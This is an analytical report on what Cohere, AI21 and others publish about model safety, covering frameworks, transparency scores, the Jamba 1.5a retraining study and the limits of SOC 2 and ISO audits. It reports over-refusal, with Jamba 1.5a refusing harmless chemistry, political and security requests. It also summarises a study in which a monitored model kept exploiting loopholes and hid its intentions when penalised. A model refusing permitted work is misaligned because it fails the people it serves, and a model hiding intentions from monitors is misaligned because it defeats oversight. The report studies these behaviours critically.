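Cohere also tested whether Command A follows its Safety Modes. In both modes, of the competing models Cohere chose for comparison, any that were better at refusing what they should refuse were worse at answering what they should answer. Another test covered misinformation, violence and hate in nine languages, which is important because Cohere's customers work in many countries.

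The safety section of the technical report gives figures for two of the four harms in the framework's table, discrimination and child sexual exploitation. It gives none for the other two, malware and insecure code, even though Cohere rates insecure code as a medium-to-high risk and promotes the model's coding ability. The section also reports no tests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

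### Command A+ and newer models

Cohere published much less about the safety of its next models. In August, Cohere's *Command A Reasoning* (2025) announced a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The announcement has a short passage on safety and a chart of internal test results. Cohere claims that the model balances safety and usefulness better than its competitors, but the text gives no figures.

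The three main public documents on Command A+ contain no safety results:

- The model card, by Cohere Labs, covers the model's architecture, hardware needs, 48 languages and use of tools. It has no section on limitations, bias or unsuitable uses.
- On the documentation page, Cohere lists Safety Modes as a feature, says that it filters toxic or harmful content out of the training data, and includes an entry for the public summary of training content that the EU AI Act requires.
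- In the launch announcement, Cohere gives scores for coding, mathematics, image understanding, translation and speed.

The missing results matter more than they would for a minor update, because Command A+ is better than its predecessors at acting on its own and its licence allows commercial use. Cohere released Command A's weights only for non-commercial purposes. Cohere says in the framework that it runs a full safety evaluation before every launch, so it presumably has scores for Command A+. A large customer can ask for them, but other people can't tell whether the model met Cohere's launch rule.

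Cohere has since announced North Mini Code, the translation model North Small Translate, and the search models Embed 5 and Rerank 5. The release notes describe their features and availability but include no safety results. The search models have fewer ways to do harm because they find and rank text rather than write it. North Mini Code writes software, so results from testing it for insecure code would be useful to anyone who runs it.

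Cohere now also hosts models from other developers, including DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, on its Model Vault service. Under its launch rule, Cohere compares new models with its own earlier ones, so it's unclear what standard it applies to other developers' models. A customer would need to look for the original developer's model card.

Cohere's one specific promise in the framework about publishing results is that it evaluates new model versions with benchmarks "like BOLD" and publishes what it finds. BOLD is a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The BOLD results are in Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, which it last updated in October 2024, over three months before it published the framework. Cohere reports there that both models rarely produce toxic text and that Command R+ shows slightly less bias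 than Command R.

Cohere's documents on Command A and Command A+ contain no BOLD results. For Command A, Cohere could reasonably say that the CV test was a good replacement, because it measures bias in a task that businesses use models for. For Command A+, it has published no results from either test.

In the older card, Cohere also advises against using the Command R models on their own for decisions that significantly affect people, such as those about jobs, housing or financial services, and warns that using their output to rank CVs can be dangerous. Cohere left both points out of the Command A+ card.

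### Promises to governments

Cohere signed a set of voluntary commitments to the White House in September 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had followed the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and public evidence from before the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

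Cohere scored zero on protecting its model weights from theft, as did ten other companies, including IBM and Meta. This doesn't mean its security was poor, because most of the commitments don't require companies to publish anything and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Cohere would probably score higher now. Its framework, published six weeks after the researchers' cut-off date, describes access controls against insiders and tighter limits on who can reach unreleased weights, both of which are close to the measures the indicators cover.

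Companies did, however, promise to report publicly on their models. Wang and colleagues divided this commitment into seven indicators, which cover a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, risks to society and adversarial testing.

Cohere appears to have fallen short of this commitment with Command A+, since it has published no safety evaluations for the model. The version Cohere signed applies to any model more powerful than the company's best existing one, and Cohere presents Command A+ as its most powerful language model yet. The companies said they would keep to the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but this did not cancel the commitments. However, they carry no penalties, and nobody monitors whether companies keep them.

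The other set of commitments came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed agreed to publish a policy on how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. According to METR, only 12 of the 20 had published a policy by December 2025, including Cohere. Most of the other policies focus on catastrophic risks, but Cohere's explains why it does not.

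### How outside reviewers rate the framework

Cohere's framework came last in the most detailed published scoring. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere scored 8%, the median was 18% and Anthropic came first with 34%. A policy that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

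Cohere scored low partly because it chose not to focus on catastrophic risks. Many of the criteria cover how a company would recognise and contain dangerous capabilities, and a company that considers these risks too speculative to plan for will score close to zero on those criteria. The researchers also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

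Other criteria apply to any kind of risk, such as whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Cohere scored 25% on this criterion because it mentions a related role without describing it in detail. The median score was zero, and only Anthropic scored higher than Cohere.

METR checked the 12 policies for nine common elements but didn't score them. Cohere's policy has the fewest, with four: security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability, and a process for updating the policy. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a schedule for evaluations.

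Cohere has made no commitment to stop when a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready, which is the only kind of halting commitment METR counts. Cohere might object to this part of the list, since its launch rule means holding back a model that has become less safe, and that is a condition for halting deployment in the ordinary sense.

Cohere also received outside feedback on the framework before publishing it, and thanks researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two organisations that study technology policy. It hasn't said what they recommended or how much of their advice it accepted.

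## What has AI21 Labs made public about the safety of its models?

AI21 Labs has publicly answered two long questionnaires, one for the Foundation Model Transparency Index and one for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has also published a study with safety scores for one model, Jamba 1.5 Mini, which it retired in May 2025. Its documentation page for the current Jamba models has no safety test results.

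### Index scores from 2023 to 2025

AI21 scored 25 points in the index in 2023, 75 in 2024 and 66 in 2025. The 2025 drop is hard to interpret because most of the indicators had changed and the average score fell by more than AI21's did.

However, Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 stopped disclosing its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. The table compares the answers about an older model, Jurassic-2, in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) with those about Jamba 1.6 in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*.

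| Fact about training | Jurassic-2 (2024 index) | Jamba 1.6 (2025 index) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Gave the size of the model instead |
| Computing work | 6 × 10²³ operations | Not disclosed |
| Duration | 8 weeks | Not disclosed |
| Energy | 570–760 megawatt-hours | Linked to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes |
| Carbon emissions | "2-300" tonnes, probably meaning 200–300 | Linked to the same programmes |

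AI21 also stopped reporting refusal rates, which reveal more about how a model behaves than these figures do. In 2024 it quoted a section of the Jurassic-2 model card on how often the model refused malicious prompts. Jurassic-2 refused 98% of the most severe prompts, such as a request for help persuading people that the Holocaust never happened, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refused 84%. For the least severe prompts, the rates were 92% for Jurassic-2 and 81% for GPT-3.5. A high refusal rate isn't always good, since one of the "low severity" prompts asked whether capital punishment should be allowed. AI21's 2025 answers give no refusal rates for Jamba 1.6.

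In one of its 2024 answers, AI21 told the researchers that it couldn't publish details of how it protected the people who prepared its training data because of its contracts, but that it could share them with customers under NDA. AI21 got no point for this answer because the researchers counted only public information.

The researchers relaxed this rule in 2025. AI21 earned three points for saying that contracts prevented it from disclosing what it paid for licensed data, who its largest business customers were and which governments used its models. It earned four more for saying that it had no bug bounty, no formal process for reporting flaws, no policy protecting outside researchers from legal action and no whistleblower policy. Such answers are useful even though they describe gaps, because a researcher who finds a flaw in Jamba can learn from them that AI21 has an email address for reports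 but doesn't promise legal protection.

### The seven risks and the leaderboard

AI21 earned three of the five points for disclosures about risk in 2025. The first was for listing the risks it considers. It named seven:

- bias
- insecure code
- toxicity
- misinformation
- personal information
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- "harmful tests", which is AI21's label for a general test of unsafe output

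The list includes CBRN weapons, although Cohere, which sells to the same kind of customer as AI21, considers such risks too speculative to set thresholds for.

The second point was for testing those risks before release and publishing the results. In 2024 AI21 had missed the equivalent points because it gave examples instead of measurements. One showed that an early version of Jurassic-2 named only Kennedy, Washington, Churchill and Lincoln when asked for history's greatest leaders, while a later version added Nelson Mandela and Mahatma Gandhi. The example illustrates a Western bias but doesn't show how common it is.

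In 2025 AI21 answered only with a link to a leaderboard run by Enkrypt AI, a company that tests language models and trains them to be safer. The researchers accepted this because the leaderboard covers most of the seven risks. Only three other companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, also earned the point. The decision was generous, because the researchers' own example of a good answer gives a score for each risk, and AI21 gave no scores for Jamba 1.6. A leaderboard is also a poor permanent record, because its owner can change the tests or remove old models.

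AI21 did not earn the third point, which was for letting outsiders repeat the tests. It claimed that "all prompts are disclosed" on two web pages about its work with Enkrypt AI and with Haize Labs, another company that looks for weaknesses in AI models. According to Stanford CRFM, the researchers found that the Enkrypt AI page had neither prompts nor code for the tests, and the Haize Labs work didn't seem to match the risks that AI21 had listed. Without the prompts, an insurer can't tell whether the bias test involved anything like a claims file.

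Two researchers checked the links in this answer, and their reasons for not awarding the point are public. A customer who received the same answer in a security questionnaire might have accepted it without checking.

### Paid testing by Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI

The last two risk indicators concern outside testers. AI21 earned a point for naming Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI as the companies it had hired. It said both had access to its models for evaluation and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and described the work as "paid consulting engagements".

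AI21 missed the other point because it didn't disclose the terms of the pre-release testing. The researchers wanted to know under what conditions the testers could publish their results, and how much control AI21 had over them. AI21 could have earned the point even with strict terms, since IBM earned it while keeping its testers' results private. Without the terms, a reader can't tell whether AI21 has linked to everything the testers found or only to the parts it liked.

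A test can still be useful when the company being tested pays for it. Companies also pay their SOC 2 auditors, but customers can usually read the full audit report. AI21 hasn't said whether customers can read the full reports from Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI.

AI21 cites Haize Labs, Enkrypt AI or both in eight of its 100 answers, and five of the eight earned points. When the researchers asked whether any body reviews important decisions about a model before release, AI21 said that it meets regularly with Haize Labs, Enkrypt AI, the OECD and selected customers. The researchers accepted this as outside oversight, although AI21 was paying Haize Labs and Enkrypt AI and selling to the customers.

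AI21 also earned a point for its risk threshold. It scores each response to a malicious prompt from 1 to 10, where 1 means the model behaved as intended and 10 means it did the opposite. The "target maximum" is 5. This limit is more explicit than Cohere's launch rule, which compares a model only with its predecessors. However, AI21 doesn't say whether the limit applies to every response or to an average, and its answers include no scores for Jamba 1.6 on this scale.

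AI21 says it keeps training a model until it meets targets for safety, quality and performance. Engineering leaders and executives then approve the release. Five to ten customers and a similar number of academics get early access, so these customers can test a model before the public sees any documentation.

### Why evidence about an older model didn't count

AI21 earned three of the five points for mitigations. It listed further training, filters and instructions to the model, and explained which risks the training was meant to reduce. It earned the third point by noting that Jamba's weights are open, which the researchers took to mean that AI21 does nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

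AI21 did not earn the point for showing how well its mitigations work. It said that the "same process" applied to Jamba 1.6 as to an earlier model, and linked to its study of Jamba 1.5a. The researchers refused the point because the results concerned only the earlier model. This was strict but reasonable. Two models can go through the same safety training and behave differently because they start with different weights and weaknesses. AI21 also did not earn the point for publishing the prompts and code behind its tests of mitigations, and neither did any other company.

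The researchers also asked whether AI21 offered special protections to business customers. AI21 replied with a list of privacy laws and security certificates, which concern information security rather than model safety. The researchers concluded that AI21 had no specific protections for businesses, and gave it the point for disclosing this.

That conclusion may be too harsh. Elsewhere in the same report, AI21 says it helps customers write system messages (standing instructions to the model), build filters and train the model further. It does much of this through direct consulting, so a large customer may get a safer version of Jamba than someone who downloads the weights.

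### The OECD questionnaire

The other questionnaire that AI21 has answered publicly is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of wealthy democracies. The OECD collects and publishes the answers. Companies choose whether to take part, and they receive no scores.

AI21 Labs' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's internal testing. AI21 has 60 "tenets", or rules for how its models should behave, which it matched to the OECD's principles for AI. For each tenet, it creates thousands of "attack prompts" meant to make the model break the rule. People review the results, which AI21 uses to train the model further.

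Even 2,000 prompts per tenet would give AI21 120,000 responses to learn from. AI21 told the index's researchers that eight of the 60 people on its model team worked on evaluations, so software or outside companies presumably do much of the checking. The OECD report doesn't include results from these tests. It names three public benchmarks, two for toxic language and one for truthfulness, but doesn't give Jamba's scores. It also says that outside companies test the models but doesn't name them.

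The OECD asked AI21 Labs whether its public documentation includes the results of safety evaluations and red teaming. AI21 responded with a paragraph about its academic roots and its habit of publishing research. It gave almost the same answer to four other questions, including one about whether it reports incidents publicly.

AI21 answered the index's question on incidents much more clearly than it answered the OECD. It said it acknowledges reports of security incidents and misuse within 72 hours and does not publish the outcome. The scoring may explain the difference. A company faces no penalty for giving the OECD a vague answer, whereas the index's researchers publish their reasons for refusing a point, and AI21 gained 19 points by responding to its draft scores.

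The OECD report is no more specific about information security. One question had five parts, including how often AI21 reviews its security measures and whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. AI21 replied in three sentences, two of them nearly identical, that it has controls at every stage and works closely with its cloud providers. When asked whether it communicates its risk management policies to users or the public, AI21 said yes and linked to its trust portal.

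AI21 has made few other public promises of this kind. It told the index's researchers that its commitments to government bodies were the OECD's AI principles. Wan and colleagues list it among the companies that had not signed the EU's code of practice.

### The Jamba 1.5a study

AI21's most detailed safety results come from *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025), a white paper by its chief AI policy officer. It describes how Enkrypt AI gave Jamba 1.5 Mini an extra round of safety training after AI21 had finished its own. One aim was to find out whether an outside company could do this using only the open weights.

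Enkrypt AI first attacked the model to find its weaknesses, then used software to generate training examples aimed at them. Each example paired a prompt with two responses, one marked acceptable and the other unacceptable. A method called direct preference optimisation adjusted the model's weights to make acceptable responses more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. Enkrypt AI repeated the process, using new attacks to generate new examples.

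The training data included 690 prompts written for Jamba and more than 50,000 from a general collection that Enkrypt AI owns. AI21 says it published the data, but the white paper links only to the Jamba set, which is just over 1% of the total. That set covers "unprofessional communication" as well as more familiar harms, which suits a model meant for offices.

Enkrypt AI then tested the original model, the retrained one (Jamba 1.5a) and several competitors. Lower scores are safer.

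| Test | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Cohere's Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 61.7 | 14.4 | 39.4 | 12.8 | 58.9 |
| Bias | 87.9 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| CBRN weapons | 14.0 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Toxicity | 13.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| Insecure code | 78.7 | 49.8 | 24.4 | 46.7 | 80.4 |

The share of harmful output fell from 61.7% to 14.4%. Boettcher doesn't give the number of prompts, but the scores of all the models on this test are consistent with a set of 180. In that case, harmful responses fell from 111 to 26, far too large a change to be due to chance.

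The other results are more mixed. Jamba 1.5a produced insecure code about twice as often as GPT-4o mini. Its bias score barely improved but was the best in the comparison. Every model scored above 80 on bias, so the test may be unusually strict. Boettcher doesn't explain what a score of 80 means, which an insurer worried about slanted summaries would need to know. The five tests also leave out misinformation and leaks of personal information, two of the seven risks that AI21 later listed for Jamba 1.6.

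Jamba 1.5a rose from 80th to 11th on Enkrypt AI's leaderboard of more than 125 models. Claude 3 Haiku ranked 21st, though it beat Jamba 1.5a on four of the five tests. Boettcher doesn't explain how the ranking combines the scores, so a customer would learn more from the test for the risk it cares about than from the rank.

#### More refusals

The safer model, Jamba 1.5a, also refused more often. Boettcher tested both models on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests meant to test ability rather than safety. The original model refused 3% of the requests at least partly, and Jamba 1.5a refused 10.2%. Complete refusals rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. The Arena Hard score dropped only slightly, from 43.4 to 42.9, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly changed.

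Boettcher presents these refusals as deliberate and responsible, but some of his examples are hard to defend. Jamba 1.5a refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical, and refused to write a critical argument about the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare. It also refused to answer two computer security questions that a company's own security staff might well ask.

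The training data may have encouraged this. In both examples that Boettcher prints, the acceptable response is a stock apology that tells the user to try a different question. A model trained on many such examples could learn to refuse anything that looks similar. The study has no separate test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like those Cohere used for Command A, so it can't show how many of the new refusals were mistakes.

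#### How far to trust the results

Enkrypt AI trained Jamba 1.5a and ran all the safety tests. If the test prompts resembled the training prompts, the model would look safer than it is on unfamiliar prompts. Boettcher doesn't say whether Enkrypt AI kept the two sets separate. The fall in harmful output is so large that a good part of it is probably real, but a customer would have reason to ask for the tests to be repeated by a company that hadn't trained the model.

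The improvement also reached few customers automatically, because Jamba 1.5a is a separate download from Enkrypt AI's page on Hugging Face. A company running the ordinary Jamba 1.5 Mini still had the version that scored 61.7%. AI21 retired Jamba 1.5 Mini from its own service on 6 May 2025, about three weeks after the date on the leaderboard results.

### The model documentation

Someone choosing a Jamba model would probably start with its documentation page, where none of this evidence appears. AI21 lists security certificates there, then discusses ethics in general terms. It says that it takes the risks of misuse and wider social harm "extremely seriously" and has measures to reduce them, but doesn't describe the measures. It calls safe use a partnership with its customers and refers them to its usage guidelines.

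AI21 is more candid in the limitations section, where it warns that Jamba sometimes contradicts itself or produces seemingly random sentences, and that it works best in English, although it officially supports nine languages. But the section has no numbers, and most of it isn't specific to Jamba. The five problems it covers (accuracy, consistency, Western bias, explainability and outdated knowledge) are the same ones AI21 named for Jurassic-2 in 2024. Jamba has a different design, so a customer might expect at least some of its weaknesses to differ.

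The Jamba page doesn't link to the Jamba 1.5a study, Enkrypt AI's leaderboard or either questionnaire. AI21's documentation has become less informative in this respect, since the Jurassic-2 model card included refusal rates.

### Results for newer Jamba models

AI21 has published directly comparable before-and-after results only for Jamba 1.5 Mini. The table shows what AI21's study, questionnaires and documentation page contain for each model generation.

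| Model | Version date | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | August 2024 | Five scores, before and after extra training |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | August 2024 | None in the Jamba 1.5a study |
| Jamba 1.6 Mini and Large | March 2025 | A link to Enkrypt AI's leaderboard, without figures |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini and Large | July 2025 | None on the documentation page |
| Jamba2 Mini and Jamba2 3B | January 2026 | None on the documentation page |

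Jamba 1.7 Large and the two Jamba2 models, which AI21 lists as current, came out after the company answered both questionnaires. They may be safer than Jamba 1.5 Mini, particularly if AI21 kept using the training process it described for Jamba 1.6, but a customer can't tell from the older scores how much safer.

Because the weights are open, anyone can run safety tests on these models, and Enkrypt AI or others may already have done so. AI21 has less reason to publish new results now that it no longer sells the models as standalone products. A company that still runs Jamba on its own servers should probably plan to do its own testing, starting with the tasks it uses the model for.

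## What does a customer find in a vendor's trust portal?

A vendor's trust portal mostly contains evidence about information security and privacy. Cohere's *Trust Center* displays ten documents, and only two are even loosely related to model safety: a certificate for how Cohere manages its AI work, and some answers about EU rules for AI models. AI21 and OpenAI also seem to use their portals mainly for security documents. A customer who can't find safety scores for Command A+ or Jamba2 in the public documentation probably won't find them in a portal either, and will have to ask the vendor.

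### Cohere's portal

Anyone can read Cohere's list of certifications, answers to common questions and short summaries of 49 controls, the rules and routines it uses to protect its service. Cohere also names nine subprocessors, outside companies that help run the service and may handle customers' data. They include Google Cloud, which hosts the service, and SendGrid, which sends its emails.

Cohere sends the SOC 2 report only to people who request it and sign an NDA. The table sorts the ten documents by subject.

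| Document | Condition Cohere states | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Request and signed NDA | Information security |
| ISO 27001 certificate | None | Information security |
| Two UK Cyber Essentials certificates | None | Information security |
| Penetration test results for the API | None | Information security |
| Penetration test results for the web application | None | Information security |
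| Rules for people who look for security flaws | None | Information security |
| Data commitments to business customers | None | Privacy |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None | Management of AI work |
| Answers about the EU AI Act | None | Regulation of AI models |

Vendors usually restrict penetration test results, so a visitor may have to request those too. Cohere also requires a signed NDA before it sends its data processing agreement, a contract about personal data.

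Seven of the ten documents concern information security and one concerns privacy. The other two, a certificate and the EU answers, are the closest to model safety, but certificates don't contain test results, and Cohere describes the answers as being about a code of practice. Cohere displays no safety evaluation, red-teaming report or model card in the portal, although its frontier framework directs readers there for information about its models.

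In its list of 49 controls, Cohere says that it encrypts data in transit, tests its backups at least once a year and tests software changes before release, but it doesn't mention testing what a model writes. Even the "acceptable use policy" on the list covers how staff use company computers and the internet, not what customers may do with a model.

A careful reader can still learn useful things from the portal. Cohere says it keeps live data out of its development and testing environments unless it needs the data to debug a customer's problem. An insurer would want to know who approves those exceptions. Cohere also tells businesses not to send health information through its hosted services, so an insurer might not be able to use them for claims files with medical details.

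### AI21's portal

When the OECD asked AI21 Labs which international standards it uses to manage AI risk, the company referred to its trust portal and named SOC 2 Type 2 and the three ISO certificates that its Jamba page also lists. ISO 27001 covers information security management, ISO 27017 adds controls for cloud services, and ISO 27018 covers personal data in public clouds.

AI21's March 2025 answer to the OECD left out ISO/IEC 42001, the one standard that deals specifically with managing AI. AI21 may have earned the certificate later, since the post announcing it, AI21 Labs' *ISO 42001*, is undated. The Jamba documentation page doesn't list it either. A customer who cares about the certificate should ask whether it is still valid.

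AI21 Labs' *Enterprise AI, Your Way* also advertises regular penetration tests and a dedicated security team, but doesn't describe what the tests cover. Audit dates are especially important here because AI21 cut more than 60% of its staff in May 2026. Before the cuts, the company had more people to carry out the controls, so a customer should look for an audit that covers the months since.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

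The SOC 2 report is usually the most detailed document in a trust portal, but few people besides the vendor's customers see it. METR, however, posted its *System and Organization Controls Report* on its website. The report covers the platform METR uses to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

The 40-page report has four parts. It opens with the opinion of the auditor, Insight Assurance, which concluded that METR had described its platform fairly and that its controls were suitable as of 1 August 2025. The auditor assumed, without testing, that the controls worked on that date and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, met its responsibilities.

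The second part is a short statement in which METR's management confirms the same points. In the third part, which contains most of the useful detail, METR describes the platform, its roughly 30 staff, its data and its procedures. For example, METR says it installs critical security patches and removes departing employees' access, both within three days. METR also defines the audit's scope here, which excludes the environments where its developers try things out.

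The last part matches METR's controls to the criteria for a SOC 2 report. These controls include a quarterly check of who has access to METR's systems. This part is less substantial than it looks because METR lists many controls more than once. The same two sentences about scanning for vulnerabilities appear under eight criteria.

#### Type 1 and Type 2

METR's report is a Type 1, which covers whether a company had suitable controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Cohere, AI21 and OpenAI have Type 2 reports, which are much stronger evidence.

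For METR's quarterly access check, a Type 1 auditor asks whether the check would keep the wrong people out if METR carried it out. A Type 2 auditor would ask for records of the checks and list any skipped check as an exception, often with METR's explanation next to it.

An auditor can find several exceptions and still give a favourable opinion if the exceptions seem minor, so a customer who reads only the opinion would miss them. METR's report lists no exceptions, but nobody tested how the controls worked, so the lack of exceptions doesn't show that they worked well.

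Insight Assurance signed METR's report on 16 December, four and a half months after the date the report describes. METR notes that it had changed its main testing software in the meantime.

#### What the auditor looks at

SOC 2 has five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Maatouk, 2024). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. METR chose security alone. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a report on every category except processing integrity. Maatouk's announcement of AI21's audit, *Continuous Security Excellence with Annual SOC 2 Report*, doesn't specify which categories the company's report covers.

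Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time. Of the five SOC 2 categories, it comes closest to covering the quality of a model's output, although the auditor would judge the system against the vendor's own objectives. An auditor could find that an insurer's claims summaries all arrived promptly and intact without noticing that they were harsher on claimants with foreign names.

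Insight Assurance audited METR's platform for running safety evaluations. The audit covered who could access the platform, how METR protected its data and how it approved software changes. It didn't cover whether the evaluation results were right, so a platform could do well in all these areas and still give a dangerous model a reassuring score.

#### Restricted use and SOC 3

Insight Assurance states that only certain people should use its report, including METR's management, users and business partners (current and prospective), and regulators who understand the subject. METR published the report anyway, so the restriction seems to be about who should rely on the auditor's conclusions. A typical SOC 2 report stays secret because of the vendor's NDA.

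Vendors have a security reason for the secrecy. METR names the products it uses for logins, passwords and managing laptops, and an attacker could use that list to plan a break-in.

A company can commission a SOC 3 report for the public. This shorter version gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and their results, so readers can't tell which controls failed. Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers security, availability and confidentiality for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, and the related Einstein platform from September 2025 to January 2026. Cohere doesn't display a SOC 3 report in its portal.

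### What an ISO certificate covers

An ISO certificate contains far less than a SOC 2 report. It typically names the company, the standard, the part of the business certified and the body that issued the certificate. For ISO 27001, that body has checked that the company has a working system for managing information security, with clear responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists which of the standard's controls the company uses and why it leaves out the rest. OpenAI includes this document in its portal.

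ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how those systems could affect people, make someone responsible and correct the problems it finds. But the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. The company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the certification body checks that the company follows its own process.

Suppose a vendor finds that its model gives harmful answers to 40% of hostile prompts. If it records the risk, decides that its customers' filters will reduce it enough, and assigns someone to review the decision in six months, it could well keep its certificate. Another vendor whose model fails on only 2% of the same prompts could lose its certificate because it kept no records.

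AI21 is an example of a certified company with an unsafe model. It says its certificate covers all its products, including the Jamba models, but Jamba 1.5 Mini gave harmful answers to most of Enkrypt AI's test prompts before it received extra safety training. The test result doesn't contradict the certificate, which is about how AI21 organises its work, not what its models write.

AI21 Labs nevertheless told customers that the certification "validates the security, reliability, and ethical standards of our entire portfolio", which is more than such a certificate can do. The main test AI21 describes in the announcement measured Jamba's ability on 500 cases, one of which asked for a 30-paragraph article on aluminium in food storage.

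The certificate is still useful because a vendor that has to record risks and name someone responsible for them is more likely to notice that a model is biased. Cohere (2025) announced its ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates on 27 June, eleven months before it released Command A+. A customer can reasonably infer that Cohere had a process for assessing the new model's risks, but not what Cohere found.

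### Penetration tests and tests of behaviour

Cohere lists separate penetration test reports for its API and its web application. It says an outside company tests its network and applications at least once a year, and that Cohere tracks serious problems until it has resolved them. ioki, a German transport technology company, says the test summary in its portal covers the scope, method and main findings.

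Testers of an API typically try to use one customer's access key to read another customer's data. They may also send malformed requests, try to get around usage limits and look for secrets in error messages. They don't normally judge the model's answers.

Someone with a valid key can test a model's behaviour through the same API without breaking anything. The insurer could submit the same claims file several hundred times, changing only the claimant's name, and compare the summaries.

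| | Penetration test of an API | Test of model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Finding ways into the service or into other customers' data | Finding harmful, biased or dangerous answers |
| Typical result | A list of flaws, ranked by severity | A failure rate for each type of harm |
| Typical fix | Repair the code | Retrain the model or add filters |
| When to repeat it | After major changes to the service | After every change of model |

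A vendor can often close a security flaw completely, and testers can confirm the fix by repeating the attack. Retraining usually makes a harmful answer less common but still possible, so a customer needs to know how often it still occurs. Behaviour test results also become unreliable when the model changes. If Cohere replaced Command A with Command A+ behind the same API, much of last year's penetration test would still apply, but last year's bias scores would not.

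The penetration test and the model tests could both leave out attacks that use hidden text in a claims file. The penetration testers may leave these attacks to the people who test the model, who may test only ordinary prompts. A customer can check the scope of the penetration test for such attacks.

### OpenAI's portal and its system cards

OpenAI publishes long system cards, but its trust portal is about as narrow as Cohere's. Customers with an account can download a SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, which follows directly from the previous report on the first half of 2025. Anyone can view the ISO 27001 certificate. OpenAI also says the parts of ChatGPT that handle payments comply with PCI DSS, a security standard for card data.

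OpenAI uses its trust portal to invite outsiders to look for security flaws. It offers them cash rewards and legal protection if they act in good faith. AI21 offered neither when it answered the 2025 transparency index. OpenAI's invitation is for security testing, so the legal protection doesn't clearly cover someone measuring how often a model gives biased answers.

One of the portal's updates, on model behaviour, links to *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a paper in which OpenAI used one language model to read another's written reasoning and catch it exploiting loopholes. When OpenAI penalised the monitored model for its "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intentions. The research is important, but a customer can't use it to judge a particular product.

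OpenAI publishes its system cards outside its trust portal. Anthropic similarly provides copies of its SOC 2 and ISO documents through a portal and publishes its system cards separately.

Keeping security audits separate from safety results makes sense because an audit covers a whole service over several months, whereas safety results apply to one model and need updating for the next. But this separation works only if the vendor publishes the safety results somewhere. Cohere did so for Command A but not for Command A+.

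A customer also can't use ISO/IEC 42001 certification to identify vendors that are open about safety. Cohere and Anthropic hold the certificate, while OpenAI doesn't list it among the four ISO certificates in its portal's introduction. Yet OpenAI publishes far more than Cohere about how its models behave.

### How reliable are the audit reports?

The vendor pays its SOC 2 auditor and decides much of what the auditor will examine. METR, for example, was responsible for describing its platform, choosing the criteria and stating its own controls. A company could have its well-run system audited, leave out a badly run one, and still truthfully advertise a SOC 2 report. Customers can catch this by checking whether the report covers the product they are buying.

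The auditor should still decide how to test the controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which created SOC 2, requires auditors to be independent. It has also warned them about deals that limit their say over an audit's scope, timing or evidence, according to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*. If safeguards can't solve the problem, the auditor should refuse the audit or withdraw from it.

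Other accountants check the auditors' work, but not often. Firms in the AICPA's peer review programme must have a review once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a firm could issue hundreds of reports in that time. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA is also scrutinising the reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work more closely. In some cases, an expert also checks the reviewer's work. Bright Defense notes that there is no federal schedule of fines for bad SOC 2 reports, so penalties come mainly from professional bodies, state accountancy boards and customers' contracts.

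#### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve, an American startup, of helping hundreds of companies get reports they hadn't earned. Delve sells software that automates audit preparation. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company produced fake evidence and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations cover ISO 27001 as well as SOC 2.

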